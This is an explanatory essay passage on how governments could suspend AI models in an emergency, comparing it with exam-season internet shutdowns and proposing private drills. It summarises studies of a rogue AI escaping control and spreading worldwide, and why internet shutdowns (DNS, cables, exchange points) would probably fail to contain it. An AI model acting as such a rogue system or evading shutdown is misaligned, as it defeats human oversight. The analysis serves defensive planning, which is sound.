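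Much of the technology for enforcing a suspension isn't ready. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) judged that governments could already inspect data centres and restrict computing there without major technical obstacles, but that chips that report their own location or enforce limits on their use lacked even working prototypes. They considered it fairly simple to shut down a dangerous AI confined to data centres, but were unsure whether anyone could shut down one that had spread across personal computers.

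### Why a worldwide internet shutdown would probably fail

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the US research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined what the United States could do alone if an AI escaped human control and spread around the world. One option was shutting down the global internet.

The first obstacle is the number of networks. Syria had two in 2024, both run by one company, while the world has about 200,000. Vermeer suggests that withdrawing the routes of the largest international carriers would make most of the internet unreachable. To do this, the US government would have to control nearly all of those carriers at once, and most are probably based abroad.

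Attacking DNS, the internet's address lookup system, would have almost no effect in a shutdown as short as Iraq's, although it looks easier because nine of the 12 organisations that run the system's central servers are based in the United States. Other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. A capable AI could also avoid DNS entirely by connecting to numerical addresses.

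Physically disconnecting the internet would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables, along with satellites and private links. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and some groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but not stop it.

Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to remove it from infected computers while coordinating without the internet. Vermeer concludes that the existing options probably won't work well and that governments should prevent such a crisis and plan with partners before one happens. (The paper also considers nuclear explosions in space to damage electronics, and specialised AI that would hunt the rogue one.)

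Exam shutdowns support Vermeer's pessimism. They succeed because a state controls a few companies within its borders and only needs to keep most people offline until a fixed time. Someone planning a worldwide shutdown would have neither advantage.

### Planned exams and sudden emergencies

An exam ministry knows when the danger starts and ends, but the US government had no such timetable in June 2026. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the restrictions on Fable and Mythos needed to last until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps in the next few weeks. Fortune reported that when the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead credited work with Anthropic to bring Fable into "alignment" with US interests. Customers could not have predicted the end date from either explanation.

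A suspension is harder to design when its length is uncertain. A water utility's customers can wait until 16:00 to ask an AI model about software, but they can't wait until an unspecified day next month.

The harm from exam cheating is also mostly local, since a candidate in Baghdad gains nothing from a service available only in Brazil. An attacker in Brazil, however, can damage a computer in Baghdad. A suspension in one country would therefore protect that country only from attackers who depend on services covered by the order.

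Governments may not know which model to suspend. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their central needs was to work out who was responsible. An exam ministry can cut the network without first identifying who is responsible for cheating.

AI models are easier to suspend worldwide than internet access because a few companies run the strongest models, and each can change its service for all users from its own servers. The US order reached foreign customers within hours, which no exam shutdown has done, because Anthropic controlled the service they were using.

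That advantage lasts only while the dangerous task requires those companies' models, and it is strongest in the country where the companies are based. Officials in Washington could probably contact every leading American provider in an hour, while a smaller country might have to rely on them to act for it.

### Whether drills would help

Regular drills would almost certainly help AI providers carry out suspensions faster. Telecom operators in Iraq have had this practice every exam season. Drills can expose problems like Anthropic's slow withdrawal of Fable 5, forgotten cloud services, agents that stop halfway and filters that don't switch off.

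But public drills would also lead users to prepare for suspensions. A company that loses its AI model for an hour every month will set up an automatic switch to a competitor. If the suspension doesn't cover that competitor, the drill will have made the next real suspension less effective. Cosmic's automatic move to Opus 4.8 shows how easily software can switch models.

No study appears to have tested which effect is larger. The British amendment would require only data centre operators to hold exercises, and they can rehearse much of the work without disrupting the public.

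Governments can get most of the benefit of public drills without holding them. A provider could activate a filter only for test accounts, on an unannounced date, and measure the time from the order to the first refusal. Officials could then check the filter with the same test queries they would use in an emergency. Ordinary users would keep their normal access and would not learn how to evade a suspension.

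A private drill would miss problems that appear only at full scale, such as thousands of agents trying to resume at 16:00. A provider could look for these problems by including a random 1% of real users for ten minutes, perhaps once a year. It could run private drills monthly, since staff change and filters that worked in January may fail on a model released in March.
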